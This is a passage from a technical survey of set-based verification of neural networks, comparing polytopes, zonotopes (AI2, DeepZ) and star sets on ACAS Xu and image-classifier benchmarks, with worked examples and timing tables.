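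Each ACAS Xu polytope took roughly 20 times as long as each polytope from the random network in 2017, so the number of polytopes does not explain these times. The random network produced 1,250 polytopes, more than any instance in the table, and needed only about 0.6 seconds for each on four cores of a slower processor. The comparison is rough because it ignores intermediate polytopes and those the program dropped. The largest difference between the two experiments is the width of the layers, which rose from seven neurons to 50.

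Tran and colleagues also found that the last two layers usually took more than half the total time. They attribute this to the many polytopes that reach those layers and the many inequalities in each polytope, since every cut adds an inequality.

They ran the same program on networks that take a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit and output a single number, which should be close to 1 for an image of a one. Only seven pixels could vary, by up to 0.7 each, so the input set was seven-dimensional. For a network with 250 neurons in five layers, the exact output range was 0.990 to 0.993, and the computation took 223 seconds on four cores. For a network with 1,000 neurons in only two layers, the program did not finish within the ten-minute limit. This result does not show whether the program had too many polytopes or spent too long on each.

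An over-approximation was far faster on the same networks but often too loose. Replacing the set with a box at every layer took 0.006 seconds on the 250-neuron network, but gave a range of 0 to 5.37, which is too wide to prove anything useful. The 1,000-neuron network has only two layers, so less error builds up from layer to layer. There the method took 0.05 seconds and gave a range of 0.78 to 1.26, which is narrow enough to show that the network still classifies the image as a one.

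Parallel computing gave less than the linear speed-up that Tran and colleagues describe. On the digit networks, four cores were 1.7 and 3.1 times as fast as one. One likely reason is that the program divides the work by incoming polytope, and the first layer receives only one. Adding cores also doesn't reduce the computation each polytope requires.

### Where the time goes

The survey by Liu and colleagues includes a short implementation of the 2017 method, which they call ExactReach. It stores polytopes in half-space description. To apply an affine map, it converts the polytope to its vertices, maps them and converts the result back to half-spaces. It then intersects the image with the region for each sign pattern and applies P_h, another affine map, to every non-empty piece. The code is meant for teaching, so it keeps the loop over all 2ⁿ patterns, which would prevent it from processing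 even one ACAS Xu layer.

Opinions differed on what made the approach slow. Liu and colleagues say it does not scale because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer, and describe the affine map as relatively easy to handle. Xiang and colleagues similarly wrote in 2017 that the key to handling deeper networks was a description that used as few polytopes as possible.

By 2020 Tran, Xiang and Johnson had changed their explanation of why the polytope method scales badly. With other co-authors, they had built the method into a verification toolbox called NNV. In *NNV*, the paper describing the toolbox, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) give two main reasons: affine maps of polytopes take a lot of computation, and the method constantly converts between half-spaces and vertices.

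The toolbox paper compares several methods on properties 3 and 4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using four cores. It leaves the polytope method out of the results because that method timed out on most of the networks. The six instances from 2019 were therefore not typical, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes them as "a few easy ACAS Xu benchmarks".

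A larger computer did not solve the problem. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019) ran the polytope method on 17 ACAS Xu instances with 90 cores and a one-hour limit. Seven timed out, including all six for properties 1 and 2, which Katz and colleagues defined with both input angles unrestricted. The other ten, all for property 3, took between 233 and 2,759 seconds. Reluplex was faster on all ten, without parallel computing. On network 2-9, the polytope method took 2,138 seconds in the earlier run with four cores and 233 seconds with 90, so it was about nine times faster with more than 22 times as many cores.

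The same experiment compared the polytope method with star sets, which split at the same unstable neurons but do not need to rewrite the inequalities after an affine map. With the same number of cores, star sets were on average more than 70 times faster. This is the best evidence that the number of pieces was not the main obstacle on these instances, since changing how the program stores each piece could not otherwise have helped so much. Liu and colleagues are still right that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case, whatever the representation, but on ACAS Xu the polytope method usually ran out of time before that limit mattered.

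### Five dimensions stored in fifty

Much of this work was avoidable. Consider the inputs that share one sign pattern in every layer so far. They form a polytope R in the input space, and on R the network so far is a single affine map

x ↦ Vx + c,

where V is the product of all the weight matrices and P matrices up to that layer. Every piece that the exact method handles is the image of such a region R under such a map. In an ACAS Xu network, R has at most five dimensions, and so does its image, but the polytope method stores and processes that image in the 50 coordinates of the layer.

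At the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, R is defined by at most 310 inequalities in five variables, of which ten come from the input box and one from each of the 300 neurons. Storing them takes 1,860 numbers, and V and c take another 300. If V preserves all five dimensions, the half-space description of the same piece in the layer's coordinates needs 310 inequalities and 45 equalities in 50 variables, or about 18,000 numbers. That is only about eight times as many, so memory is not the main issue.

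The larger saving is in the operations, none of which needs a list of vertices. A program that keeps R and V applies the next affine map by multiplying V and c by the weight matrix and adding the bias to c. This takes about 15,000 multiplications and leaves R unchanged. To set an inactive neuron to zero, the program replaces one row of V and one entry of c with zeros. Finding the range of a neuron takes two linear programs in five variables, compared with 50 variables in the polytope method. A split adds one inequality to R.

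Keeping R would also let the algorithm return counterexamples, which the 2017 version cannot do. If the image of R intersects U, the linear program that detects the intersection gives an input x in R that the network maps into U.

The polytope method could have made some of these savings without a new representation by using substitution instead of conversion whenever a map preserves the set's dimension. This should often be possible in ACAS Xu, where the sets are so flat.

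Substitution is not enough for networks with many inputs. When every pixel of a digit image can vary, R has 784 dimensions, and an affine map into a narrower layer collapses many of them. Tran and colleagues report that in their star-set experiments, neither the polytope method nor Reluplex could handle digit networks with such inputs. Keeping R and V still avoids writing out the affine image, but it does not reduce the number of pieces. With 784 inputs, the bound from hyperplane arrangements allows every sign pattern in a first layer of up to 784 neurons.

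## Zonotopes and their cheap affine maps, 2018 onward

A zonotope is the set of points c + Gα, where each of the q coordinates of α ranges freely between −1 and 1. The vector c is the centre, and each column of the matrix G is a generator, a direction in which the set extends equally far both ways. A box is a zonotope with one generator per axis, and every zonotope is an affine image of a box. In 2018 two verifiers, AI2 and DeepZ, began to use zonotopes to represent the sets they propagate through neural networks. Affine maps of zonotopes are easy to compute, but a verifier that uses them can no longer split a set exactly at an unstable neuron.

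### Affine maps as matrix products

Substituting x = c + Gα into y = Wx + b gives

y = (Wc + b) + (WG)α.

The vector α ranges over the same box as before, so the image is the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. This is exact for every W, including singular ones, and requires no variable elimination. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) estimate in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* that a map from n dimensions to m takes about m × n × q operations. Setting an inactive neuron to zero only requires clearing one row of G and one entry of c.

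The cube from the earlier example has its centre at the origin and the identity matrix as G. The layer y₁ = x₁ + x₃, y₂ = x₂ + x₃ has the weight matrix W with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Since WG = W, the generators of the image are the columns of W: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). They define the same hexagon that Fourier–Motzkin elimination gave. Setting α to (1, 1, 1) gives the corner (2, 2), and (1, −1, 1) gives (2, 0). For the 50-dimensional box mapped to five dimensions, the centre and generators take only 255 numbers.

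Finding the largest value of a linear function a·y over a zonotope is also easy. Writing gᵢ for the generators,

a·y = a·c + (a·g₁)α₁ + … + (a·g_q)α_q.

Each αᵢ can vary independently, so the maximum occurs when αᵢ is 1 wherever a·gᵢ is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. The maximum is then a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·g_q|. For y₁ − y₂ in the hexagon, a = (1, −1) and its products with the three generators are 1, −1 and 0, so the maximum is 2, as before. A neuron's range is its entry in c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G, so computing it requires no linear programs.

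This formula also shows whether a zonotope reaches a single unsafe half-space. When several inequalities define U, a verifier can quickly test each half-space separately, and the zonotope misses U if it misses at least one of them. If it reaches them all, it may still miss their intersection, so the verifier has to solve a linear program to find out.

### AI2 and the problem of cutting

Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, because c − Gα belongs to it whenever c + Gα does. A cut usually destroys this symmetry. The diamond in the opening example is a zonotope with centre (1, −1) and generators (1, −1) and (1, 1). The line y₁ = 0 cuts off a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry. A program that stores only zonotopes therefore has to over-approximate at an unstable neuron.

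*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) verifies neural networks using abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis that replaces infinite sets of program states with simpler sets that contain them. According to *When to Trust AI* (2023), AI2 separates the active and inactive cases of a ReLU with a "meet" operation, which intersects a zonotope with a half-space, and combines the results with a "join". These intersections and unions are not generally zonotopes, so both operations can add points that the network never produces.

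AI2 can also postpone the join and keep a limited number of separate zonotopes. This recovers some of the lost precision, because a union of zonotopes need not be convex. In the opening example, the unsafe region where y₁ ≥ 2 and y₂ ≥ 0.25 overlaps every convex set that contains the layer's outputs, but two zonotopes can contain the outputs and avoid the region. One is the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and the other is the tilted square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), which contains the triangle. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) similarly describes a small network with a property that can be proved with two zonotopes but not with a single zonotope or a box. Without a limit, the number of zonotopes could double at every unstable neuron.

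Gehr and colleagues focused mainly on local robustness, which means that a network gives the same label to every input near a given one. They tested AI2 on 20 networks with up to 53,000 neurons. These included convolutional networks, whose layers are affine maps that apply the same few weights at every position in an image. One test covered every image made by brightening any of the 84 brightest pixels of a handwritten 8, more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images in 64-bit arithmetic. One zonotope represents this set exactly, and a single pass proved that the network labels every image in it as an 8.

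Urban and Miné report that AI2 took less than ten seconds on average to verify fully connected networks with up to 18,000 hidden neurons trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. On the largest convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, zonotopes were not much more precise than boxes.

### DeepZ and the parallelogram relaxation

Later in 2018, the same research group replaced the meet and join with a formula for each neuron. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) considered AI2's treatment of the ReLU slow and imprecise because it relies on a join. Their verifier, DeepZ, instead encloses the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram.

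Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Draw the line y = λx with a slope λ between 0 and 1. It touches the graph of max(x, 0) at the origin and never rises above it. The graph is convex, so its greatest height above this line occurs at one end of the range. That height is −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u, and a parallel upper line has to clear both. Increasing λ raises the first height and lowers the second, so the gap between the lines is smallest when the two are equal:

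λ = u/(u − l), with gap h = −ul/(u − l).

The area of the parallelogram is h(u − l), so this slope minimises the area as well. The program then replaces the neuron's output with

y = λx + h/2 + (h/2)α_new,

where α_new is an additional coordinate between −1 and 1. In matrix terms, it multiplies the neuron's row of G by λ, adjusts the centre, and adds one generator whose only non-zero entry is h/2. Singh and colleagues note that the time for each neuron is proportional to the number of generators. If a neuron is always active or always inactive over the current set, the step is exact and adds nothing.

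Gehr and colleagues have a small example that *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) reuses. It starts from a zonotope with centre (1, 2) and generators (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and applies the layer y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, y₂ = x₂. The image has centre (0, 2) and generators (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The second neuron ranges from 1 to 3, so its ReLU changes nothing. The first ranges from l = −2 to u = 2 and is unstable. The formula gives λ = 0.5 and h = 1, so the new first coordinate is

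0.5 + 0.25α₁ + 0.5α₂ − 0.25α₃ + 0.5α₄,

which ranges from −1 to 2. The true range is 0 to 2, so the relaxation allows negative outputs that no ReLU can produce.

A slope of λ = 0 would have given the correct range, but its parallelogram has an area of 8 instead of 4 and discards all information about how this output depends on the inputs. The diamond from the opening example shows why that information matters. The sum of the layer's two outputs is at most 3, which the parallelograms bound by 3.5 and a box that bounds each output separately bounds by 4. For each output on its own, the box gives the correct minimum of 0, while the parallelograms give −0.75. Neither enclosure is always better, and choosing the smallest area at each neuron does not guarantee the smallest set at the end of the network. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope too computationally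 demanding.

DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors, which Katz and colleagues had left to future work in Reluplex. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds its endpoints outwards, so its results remain sound in floating-point arithmetic.

On an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, where every pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ verified 97% of the images, in 133 seconds on average. The polytope method had timed out on a digit network with only 1,000 neurons, but it was computing the exact set. We also cannot predict from the 97% how DeepZ would do on a network with less favourable weights.

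### How error and generators build up with depth

Affine maps add no error, but they multiply the errors from earlier layers by the weights. Wider ranges make more neurons unstable. They also make each relaxation looser, since doubling l and u doubles the gap h. The over-approximation can therefore grow rapidly with depth, even though each relaxation is the best available for its neuron.

The number of generators grows too. Each unstable neuron adds one, so the total is at most the number of inputs plus the number of neurons. For an ACAS Xu network this maximum is 305, and mapping 305 generators through a 50-by-50 weight matrix takes about 760,000 multiplications, which is negligible on a modern computer. A network with 784 inputs and 88,500 hidden neurons could accumulate about 89,000 generators. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the generator matrix G would then have nearly 900 million entries,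 so the affine map would be a large matrix product.

A program can limit this growth by replacing several generators with a box that encloses their combined effect, a step known as order reduction. The half-width of the box along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the removed generators' entries on that axis. The box needs one generator per axis, so the step helps only if it removes more generators than the space has dimensions. The step is sound, but it discards dependencies between coordinates. Replacing all three generators of the hexagon leaves two and produces the square with both coordinates between −2 and 2, which again includes the unreachable point (2, −2). Programs usually remove generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis, since enclosing those in a box enlarges the set only slightly.

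The loss can be small in practice. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, used networks in which each layer of 200 neurons added about 200 generators. Keeping only 128 generators reduced the share of the input plane that they could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points, because nearly all the discarded generators were tiny. These networks had only two inputs, and sets with hundreds of important directions may not compress as well.

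### Training networks so that their sets stay small

Much of the accumulated error depends on the weights, so another approach is to choose weights that keep it small. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) do this with set-based training. For each training image, they propagate a zonotope of slightly altered images through the network and minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary classification loss at the centre of the output zonotope and the size of that zonotope. They measure size by the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, because computing the volume of a zonotope takes a lot of computation. The gradient of the size term pulls every output towards the centre.

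They compared this with three other training methods on a six-layer convolutional network. TRADES trains against simulated attacks, IBP propagates boxes, and SABR propagates smaller boxes. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, and the second is the percentage that one zonotope pass can verify without splitting. Pixels can change by up to 0.1 for MNIST, 2/255 for CIFAR-10, 0.01 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

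| Data | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 0.0 | 46.5 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 37.8 |
| SVHN | 91.3 / 0.0 | 72.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 28.1 / 0.0 | 9.6 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 0.0 |

Zonotope verification results depend heavily on the network. The networks in the TRADES column are the most accurate and the hardest to attack, but a zonotope pass verifies none of their answers. On MNIST, Koller and colleagues measured an average output set size of 276 for TRADES and 1.85 for set-based training.

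Set-based training verified the most images only on MNIST, by a small margin. On the other datasets it kept more accuracy than the two box methods, but at least one of them verified more images. On TinyImageNet it verified almost nothing. The comparison may also put SABR at a disadvantage, because researchers normally verify its networks with slower methods that split the problem.

Affine maps remain matrix products here, and a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them for many images at once, but training is slower than usual because every step carries a generator matrix instead of a single vector. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) extend this approach by training a network to separate the states that a physical system can reach from the unsafe ones. Their loss is zero only if the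 required conditions hold over entire sets, so reaching zero proves the system safe without separate verification.

### Using the output to shrink the input set

When a zonotope pass is inconclusive, its result can still rule out part of the input set. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) do this in *Out of the Shadows* by using the fact that the layers change c and G but never α. The coordinates of α that describe the input stay the same in the output, and the relaxations add new ones after them. Koller et al. call the box containing α a latent space, and every set in the network is a projection of it.

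Suppose U is the set where Ay ≤ b, and the output zonotope is c + G₁α₁ + G₂α₂, where α₁ contains the input coordinates and α₂ the rest. Every unsafe input must then satisfy

AG₁α₁ ≤ b − Ac + |AG₂|**1**,

where the last term adds up the absolute values in each row of AG₂ to allow for the worst case of α₂. The program can discard every other input. It repeats the pass on the smaller set, where the ranges are narrower and the relaxations tighter, and splits the set if the result is still inconclusive.

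In one of their examples, the input set is a square and the first output is 1 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂, where α₁ and α₂ are now single coordinates. The unsafe region is where this output is at least 1.5, so unsafe inputs must satisfy α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1. That leaves a triangle with an eighth of the square's area.

The triangle is not a zonotope, and finding exact ranges over it would require linear programs. To avoid them, Koller and colleagues enclose the allowed values of α in a box, using a quick bound inspired by Fourier–Motzkin elimination. In the example, the box has α₁ between 0 and 1 and α₂ between −1 and 0, so it keeps a quarter of the square instead of the triangle's eighth. But the next pass starts from an ordinary zonotope, and its affine maps take as little computation as before.

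On property 3 of ACAS Xu, the refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 24,786 to 1,024. Processing 1,024 sets at a time took an average of 1.8 seconds per instance on a GPU and 5.7 seconds on a CPU. The GPU was slower than the CPU when processing one set at a time, so its advantage comes from large batches.

Koller and colleagues also ran their program, built with the CORA toolbox, on seven benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024 and compared it with the published results of the five leading tools. It matched the best result on three. It fell furthest behind on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where it solved 84.3% of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. They used their own server, so differences in hardware may have affected the results.

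### Polynomial zonotopes

Letting the sets curve can also reduce the error. In a polynomial zonotope, products of powers of the coordinates of α can multiply the generators. With one coordinate α, the generator (1, 0) multiplied by α and the generator (0, 1) multiplied by α² give the points (α, α²), which form part of a parabola. This set is not convex, so no ordinary zonotope can represent it.

Curves can follow a ReLU more closely than straight lines can. For an input between −2 and 2, the parallelogram relaxation is the line x/2 + 1/2 with an error of up to 1/2 either way. The quadratic x²/4 + x/2 + 1/8 is never off by more than 1/8 over the same range.

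An affine map still multiplies the centre and the generators by W, and leaves the exponents unchanged. The computation per generator is therefore the same, but products of terms can create many more generators. Polynomial zonotopes also lose the simple formula for the maximum, because the same coordinate can appear in several terms, so a program can no longer treat those terms independently. For example, bounding α² and −α separately gives a minimum of −1 for α² − α, while the true minimum is −0.25. Koller and colleagues wrote in 2025 that polynomial zonotopes can enclose outputs more tightly than ordinary ones but require too much computation for large networks.

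Xie and Alanwar's 2026 method for polynomial zonotopes uses Chebyshev polynomials to approximate smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh. Most existing tools use Taylor polynomials, which match the function closely at the centre of the range. The sigmoid's Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero, and on a wider range extra terms make the approximation worse. Chebyshev polynomials spread the error over the whole range. On inputs from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 was off by up to 3.46, too much to be useful for a function with values between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree was off by at most 0.00044.

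The improvement was smaller across a whole network. Xie and Alanwar took an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and varied the brightness and contrast of 60 test images. For contrast changes of up to 30%, the Chebyshev version certified the full range on 58 images and the Taylor version on 52. Interval arithmetic, which propagates boxes, certified none. The input sets needed only two coordinates of α, one for brightness and one for contrast. Their current implementation does not let each pixel vary separately, which would need 784 coordinates.

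The two versions differ only in the activation step, so their affine maps take the same amount of computation. But the change does not help with ReLU networks. Xie and Alanwar found no improvement on a ReLU controller, and the Chebyshev version did slightly worse than the Taylor version on single ReLU layers.

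## Star sets and the move to linear programming, 2019 onward

In 2019 Tran and colleagues brought star sets to neural network verification. A star set is the set of points c + Gα where α ranges over a polytope P, called the predicate polytope, which a program stores as a list of inequalities. A zonotope is the special case where P is the box with every coordinate of α between −1 and 1. Allowing other polytopes makes exact cuts possible again, while affine maps still change only c and G. However, finding a neuron's range requires solving linear programs, whereas a zonotope needs only one short sum.

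### Origins in linear systems

Star sets come from the study of physical systems that follow linear differential equations. *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* (Duggirala and Viswanathan, 2016) introduced them, using the superposition principle: in a linear system, a change to the starting state has a proportional effect later on, and the effects of several changes add up. A program can therefore follow a set of starting states c + Gα by simulating only the centre and one displaced point per generator, which takes at most n + 1 simulations for an n-dimensional system. The later set has a new centre and new generators, but the predicate P on α stays the same.

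Their example is a car at position 3 with speed 3 and acceleration 2. After two units of time, it is at position 13 with speed 7. If the car starts one unit further along, it ends one unit further along. If it starts one unit faster, it ends two units further along and one unit faster. These two displacements are the new generators whether the starting states form a square or a disc, because the shape only affects P.

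In *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) defined P as a list of linear inequalities, so that a linear program could check safety. They also allowed more generators than dimensions, because outside disturbances add generators at every time step. Their largest test system had 10,914 dimensions, about a hundred times as many as existing tools could handle.

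The affine map in a network layer also satisfies superposition. Although the ReLU does not, it is linear on each side of a split, so the method still works if the program can also cut star sets exactly.

### Why maps and cuts are both easy

Any polytope is a star set with c = 0, the identity matrix as G, and the polytope itself as P. Conversely, every star set with a bounded P is an affine image of a polytope, and so is itself a polytope. Star sets therefore represent the same shapes as polytopes, and converting an input set to a star set takes no computation.

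For an affine map, substitute x = c + Gα into y = Wx + b:

y = (Wc + b) + (WG)α, with α still in P.

The calculation is the same as for a zonotope and does not depend on the shape of P, so it is exact for every W, including singular ones.

For a cut, suppose the program keeps only the points with h·x ≤ g. Substituting again gives

(hᵀG)α ≤ g − h·c.

This is one linear inequality in α. Adding it to P leaves c and G unchanged and gives exactly the part of the set inside the half-space.

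A star set is empty exactly when P is empty, which one linear program can determine. Coordinate i of x equals cᵢ + rᵢα, where rᵢ is row i of G, so its range comes from minimising and maximising rᵢα over P. For the five operations that a verifier needs, star sets compare with zonotopes as follows:

| Operation | Zonotope | Star set |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Multiply c and G by W, add b to c | The same |
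| Range of a coordinate | Sum of absolute values in one row | Two linear programs |
| Cut by a half-space | Usually not exact | Add one inequality to P |
| Set a coordinate to zero | Clear one row of G and one entry of c | The same |
| Test for emptiness | Never empty | One linear program |

No operation on star sets eliminates a variable or lists vertices.

### The exact algorithm, neuron by neuron

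The exact algorithm splits at the same unstable neurons as the polytope method. For each incoming star set, it

- applies the layer's affine map to c and G
- finds the range of every neuron's input
- leaves the set alone at a neuron whose input is never negative
- clears the neuron's row of G and entry of c if its input is never positive
- otherwise makes two copies, adding "input ≥ 0" to P in one of them, and adding "input ≤ 0" and clearing the row and entry in the other.

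The hexagon from the earlier examples is the star set with c = 0, rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) in G, and the cube as P. The first neuron's input is y₁ = α₁ + α₃, which ranges from −2 to 2, so the neuron is unstable. One copy of the star set keeps G and adds α₁ + α₃ ≥ 0 to the six inequalities of the cube. It represents the right half of the hexagon. The other copy adds α₁ + α₃ ≤ 0 and replaces the first row of G with zeros. It represents the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2), which is where the ReLU maps the left half.

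The second neuron, y₂ = α₂ + α₃, is unstable on both copies. Splitting both gives four star sets with eight inequalities each. With both neurons active, the set is the square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). The other three sets are two of the square's sides and its corner at the origin, so the layer's reachable set is the square. The 2019 polytope program would have dropped the flattened segment after the first split. The published star algorithm has no check for this, so it carries all four sets into the next layer.

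The same approach works for other piecewise linear activation functions. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives the rules for several of them. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so the program scales the row of G instead of clearing it. The hard tanh clips its input at both ends of a range, so one neuron can produce three star sets.

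### Where the work went

After a cut, the quick zonotope formula no longer gives exact ranges. On the right half of the hexagon, it would still return −2 to 2 for y₁, although the new inequality rules out negative values. Computing an exact range requires linear programs that account for every inequality in P. A layer of 50 neurons can require up to 100 linear programs for each incoming star set.

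Each split also adds an inequality to P. Tran and colleagues show that for a network with N neurons, an input set defined by p inequalities and an unsafe set defined by s, the last check on each piece is a linear program with at most N + p + s inequalities. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, this limit is 314 inequalities in five variables. Each program is small for a modern solver, but the number of programs makes verification difficult.

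Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, counted 91,762 linear programs for neuron ranges when they computed the exact reachable set for property 3 on network 1-6. Only 1,886 of these were unavoidable, because the neuron's input could take either sign. The other 98% only confirmed that a neuron was stable. A rougher estimate can often confirm this faster, so later tools enclose each star set in a zonotope and solve a linear program only when the zonotope doesn't determine the sign, as Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) did in *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*.

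Star sets do not reduce the number of pieces, which can still reach 2ᴺ. Antal and colleagues ran their own C++ version of the exact algorithm on property 1 and proved it for all 45 networks. The final number of star sets ranged from 39,835 to 1,296,311, and the running time from 50 minutes to 37 hours on machines with 16 cores.

That is between 0.06 and 0.17 seconds per final star set. In the 2019 experiments with the polytope method, each final polytope took 10 to 16 seconds on four cores. The programs and machines differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap of about a hundredfold is hard to explain by hardware alone. Liu and colleagues blamed the slowness of the polytope method on the number of pieces. That explanation fits star sets better than it fits polytopes, because each star set takes so little time.

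### Recovering every unsafe input

If the program starts with c = 0 and the identity matrix as G, then α is the network's input. The exact algorithm never changes what α represents, so the P of each final star set is a region of the input space. After the last layer, the program adds the inequalities of U to each P using the cut formula. Each P then contains the inputs that produce its star set's sign pattern and an unsafe output, and the union of these regions is the set of all counterexamples.

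Tran and colleagues tried this on network 2-8 with the inputs of property 3 and a different unsafe set, chosen so that some of the network's outputs would fall inside it. The reachable set consisted of 421 star sets, 60 of which intersected the unsafe set. Once the reachable set had been computed, building the full set of unsafe inputs from those 60 took about a second.

This is also a reason to keep star sets that add nothing to the reachable set. The segment in the hexagon example lies inside the other piece, but it comes from different inputs. If the program dropped the segment, it would miss any counterexamples among those inputs.

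Tran and colleagues acknowledge that random simulation can often find a single counterexample efficiently. They suggest using the complete set to retrain the network.

### One star set per layer

Tran and colleagues also gave an over-approximate version that avoids splitting by keeping a single star set. Suppose the input x of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Over this range, the graph of max(x, 0) consists of two segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with corners at these three points.

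Two sides of the triangle give y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The third joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it has slope u/(u − l) and gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The program introduces a new coordinate α_new for the neuron's output, and writes x as cᵢ + rᵢα. It then adds three inequalities to P:

- α_new ≥ 0
- α_new ≥ cᵢ + rᵢα
- α_new ≤ u(cᵢ + rᵢα − l)/(u − l).

Finally, it sets row i of G and entry i of c to zero, then adds a generator with a 1 in row i and zeros elsewhere, so that the neuron's output equals α_new.

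When all terms in α are on the left, the constant on the right of the third inequality is u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l). The algorithm listing in the 2019 paper has ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l), apparently by mistake, since the formula in the main text is correct. With l = −2, u = 2 and cᵢ = 0, the constant should be 1, but the listing gives −1. At x = 2, the third inequality would then require an output of at most 0, although the true output is 2. A program that followed the listing would exclude reachable outputs and could report an unsafe network as safe.

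The triangle has half the area of the parallelogram that DeepZ uses for the same l and u. In the hexagon example, the two neurons add coordinates α₄ and α₅, each between 0 and 2, and the result is exactly the square that previously required four star sets. A zonotope would allow outputs as low as −1. For the diamond in the opening example, the star set bounds the sum of the two outputs by 3.5, as the parallelograms do, and gives each output a minimum of 0, as the box does. The star set still cannot prove this example safe, because a single star set is convex.

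Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three inequalities to P. For an ACAS Xu network with a box of inputs, P can grow to 305 variables and 910 inequalities, compared with five variables and 310 inequalities in the exact version. There is only one star set, but its linear programs can be much larger. On property 1, Antal and colleagues' implementation took 38 minutes on average, and up to four hours, to compute this set. It proved the property for none of the 45 networks, although all of them satisfy it.

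The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron only if x is treated as a single number. But x is a weighted sum of several inputs, and Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues obtained tighter relaxations in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* by considering those inputs separately. For example, suppose a neuron computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, its output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 1. The inequality y ≤ 1 + x₂ holds for all inputs in this range and lowers the upper bound at that point to 0.

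### The 2019 and 2020 comparisons

Tran and colleagues' 2019 paper reports that exact star sets were on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex on 17 ACAS Xu instances. The speed-up ranged from 4 to 62 times and was lowest on the instance that took longest, property 1 on network 1-1. Most of the average speed-up came from parallel computing, since the star-set program had 90 cores and Reluplex doesn't run in parallel. For property 3 on network 2-8, star sets took 790 seconds on one core and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, the star-set time fell to 80 seconds.

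Star sets were on average more than 70 times faster than the polytope method. This comparison is a fairer measure of the representation because both programs used 90 cores. On the ten instances that both finished, star sets were 36 to 80 times faster. The higher average also includes instances where the polytope method reached its one-hour limit, for which the ratios are only lower bounds.

Some of the 2019 results for properties 1 and 2 are hard to reconcile with later ones. The 2019 paper lists five instances of property 2 as safe, but Antal and colleagues found violations on four of the same networks. It also reports that a single star set, and even a zonotope, proved property 1 on network 1-1, while Antal and colleagues' over-approximation failed to prove it. Perhaps the 2019 experiments used smaller input sets or different output limits. Either would affect the absolute times more than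 the comparison between methods that ran on the same instances.

In 2020, Tran and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing their NNV toolbox on properties 3 and 4 for all 45 networks using four cores of a desktop computer. For each property, 42 networks are safe and three are not. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. ReluVal propagates intervals with symbolic bounds and splits the input box when the bounds are too wide. DeepPoly, from the same group as DeepZ, keeps the upper side of the triangle and only one of its two lower sides.

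| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Total time (s) | Property 4: proved safe | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 | 42 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 42 | 19,466 | 42 | 8,470 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 | 42 | 27 |
| Exact star sets | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| Approximate star set | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| DeepPoly | 10 | 72 | 0 | 7 |
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

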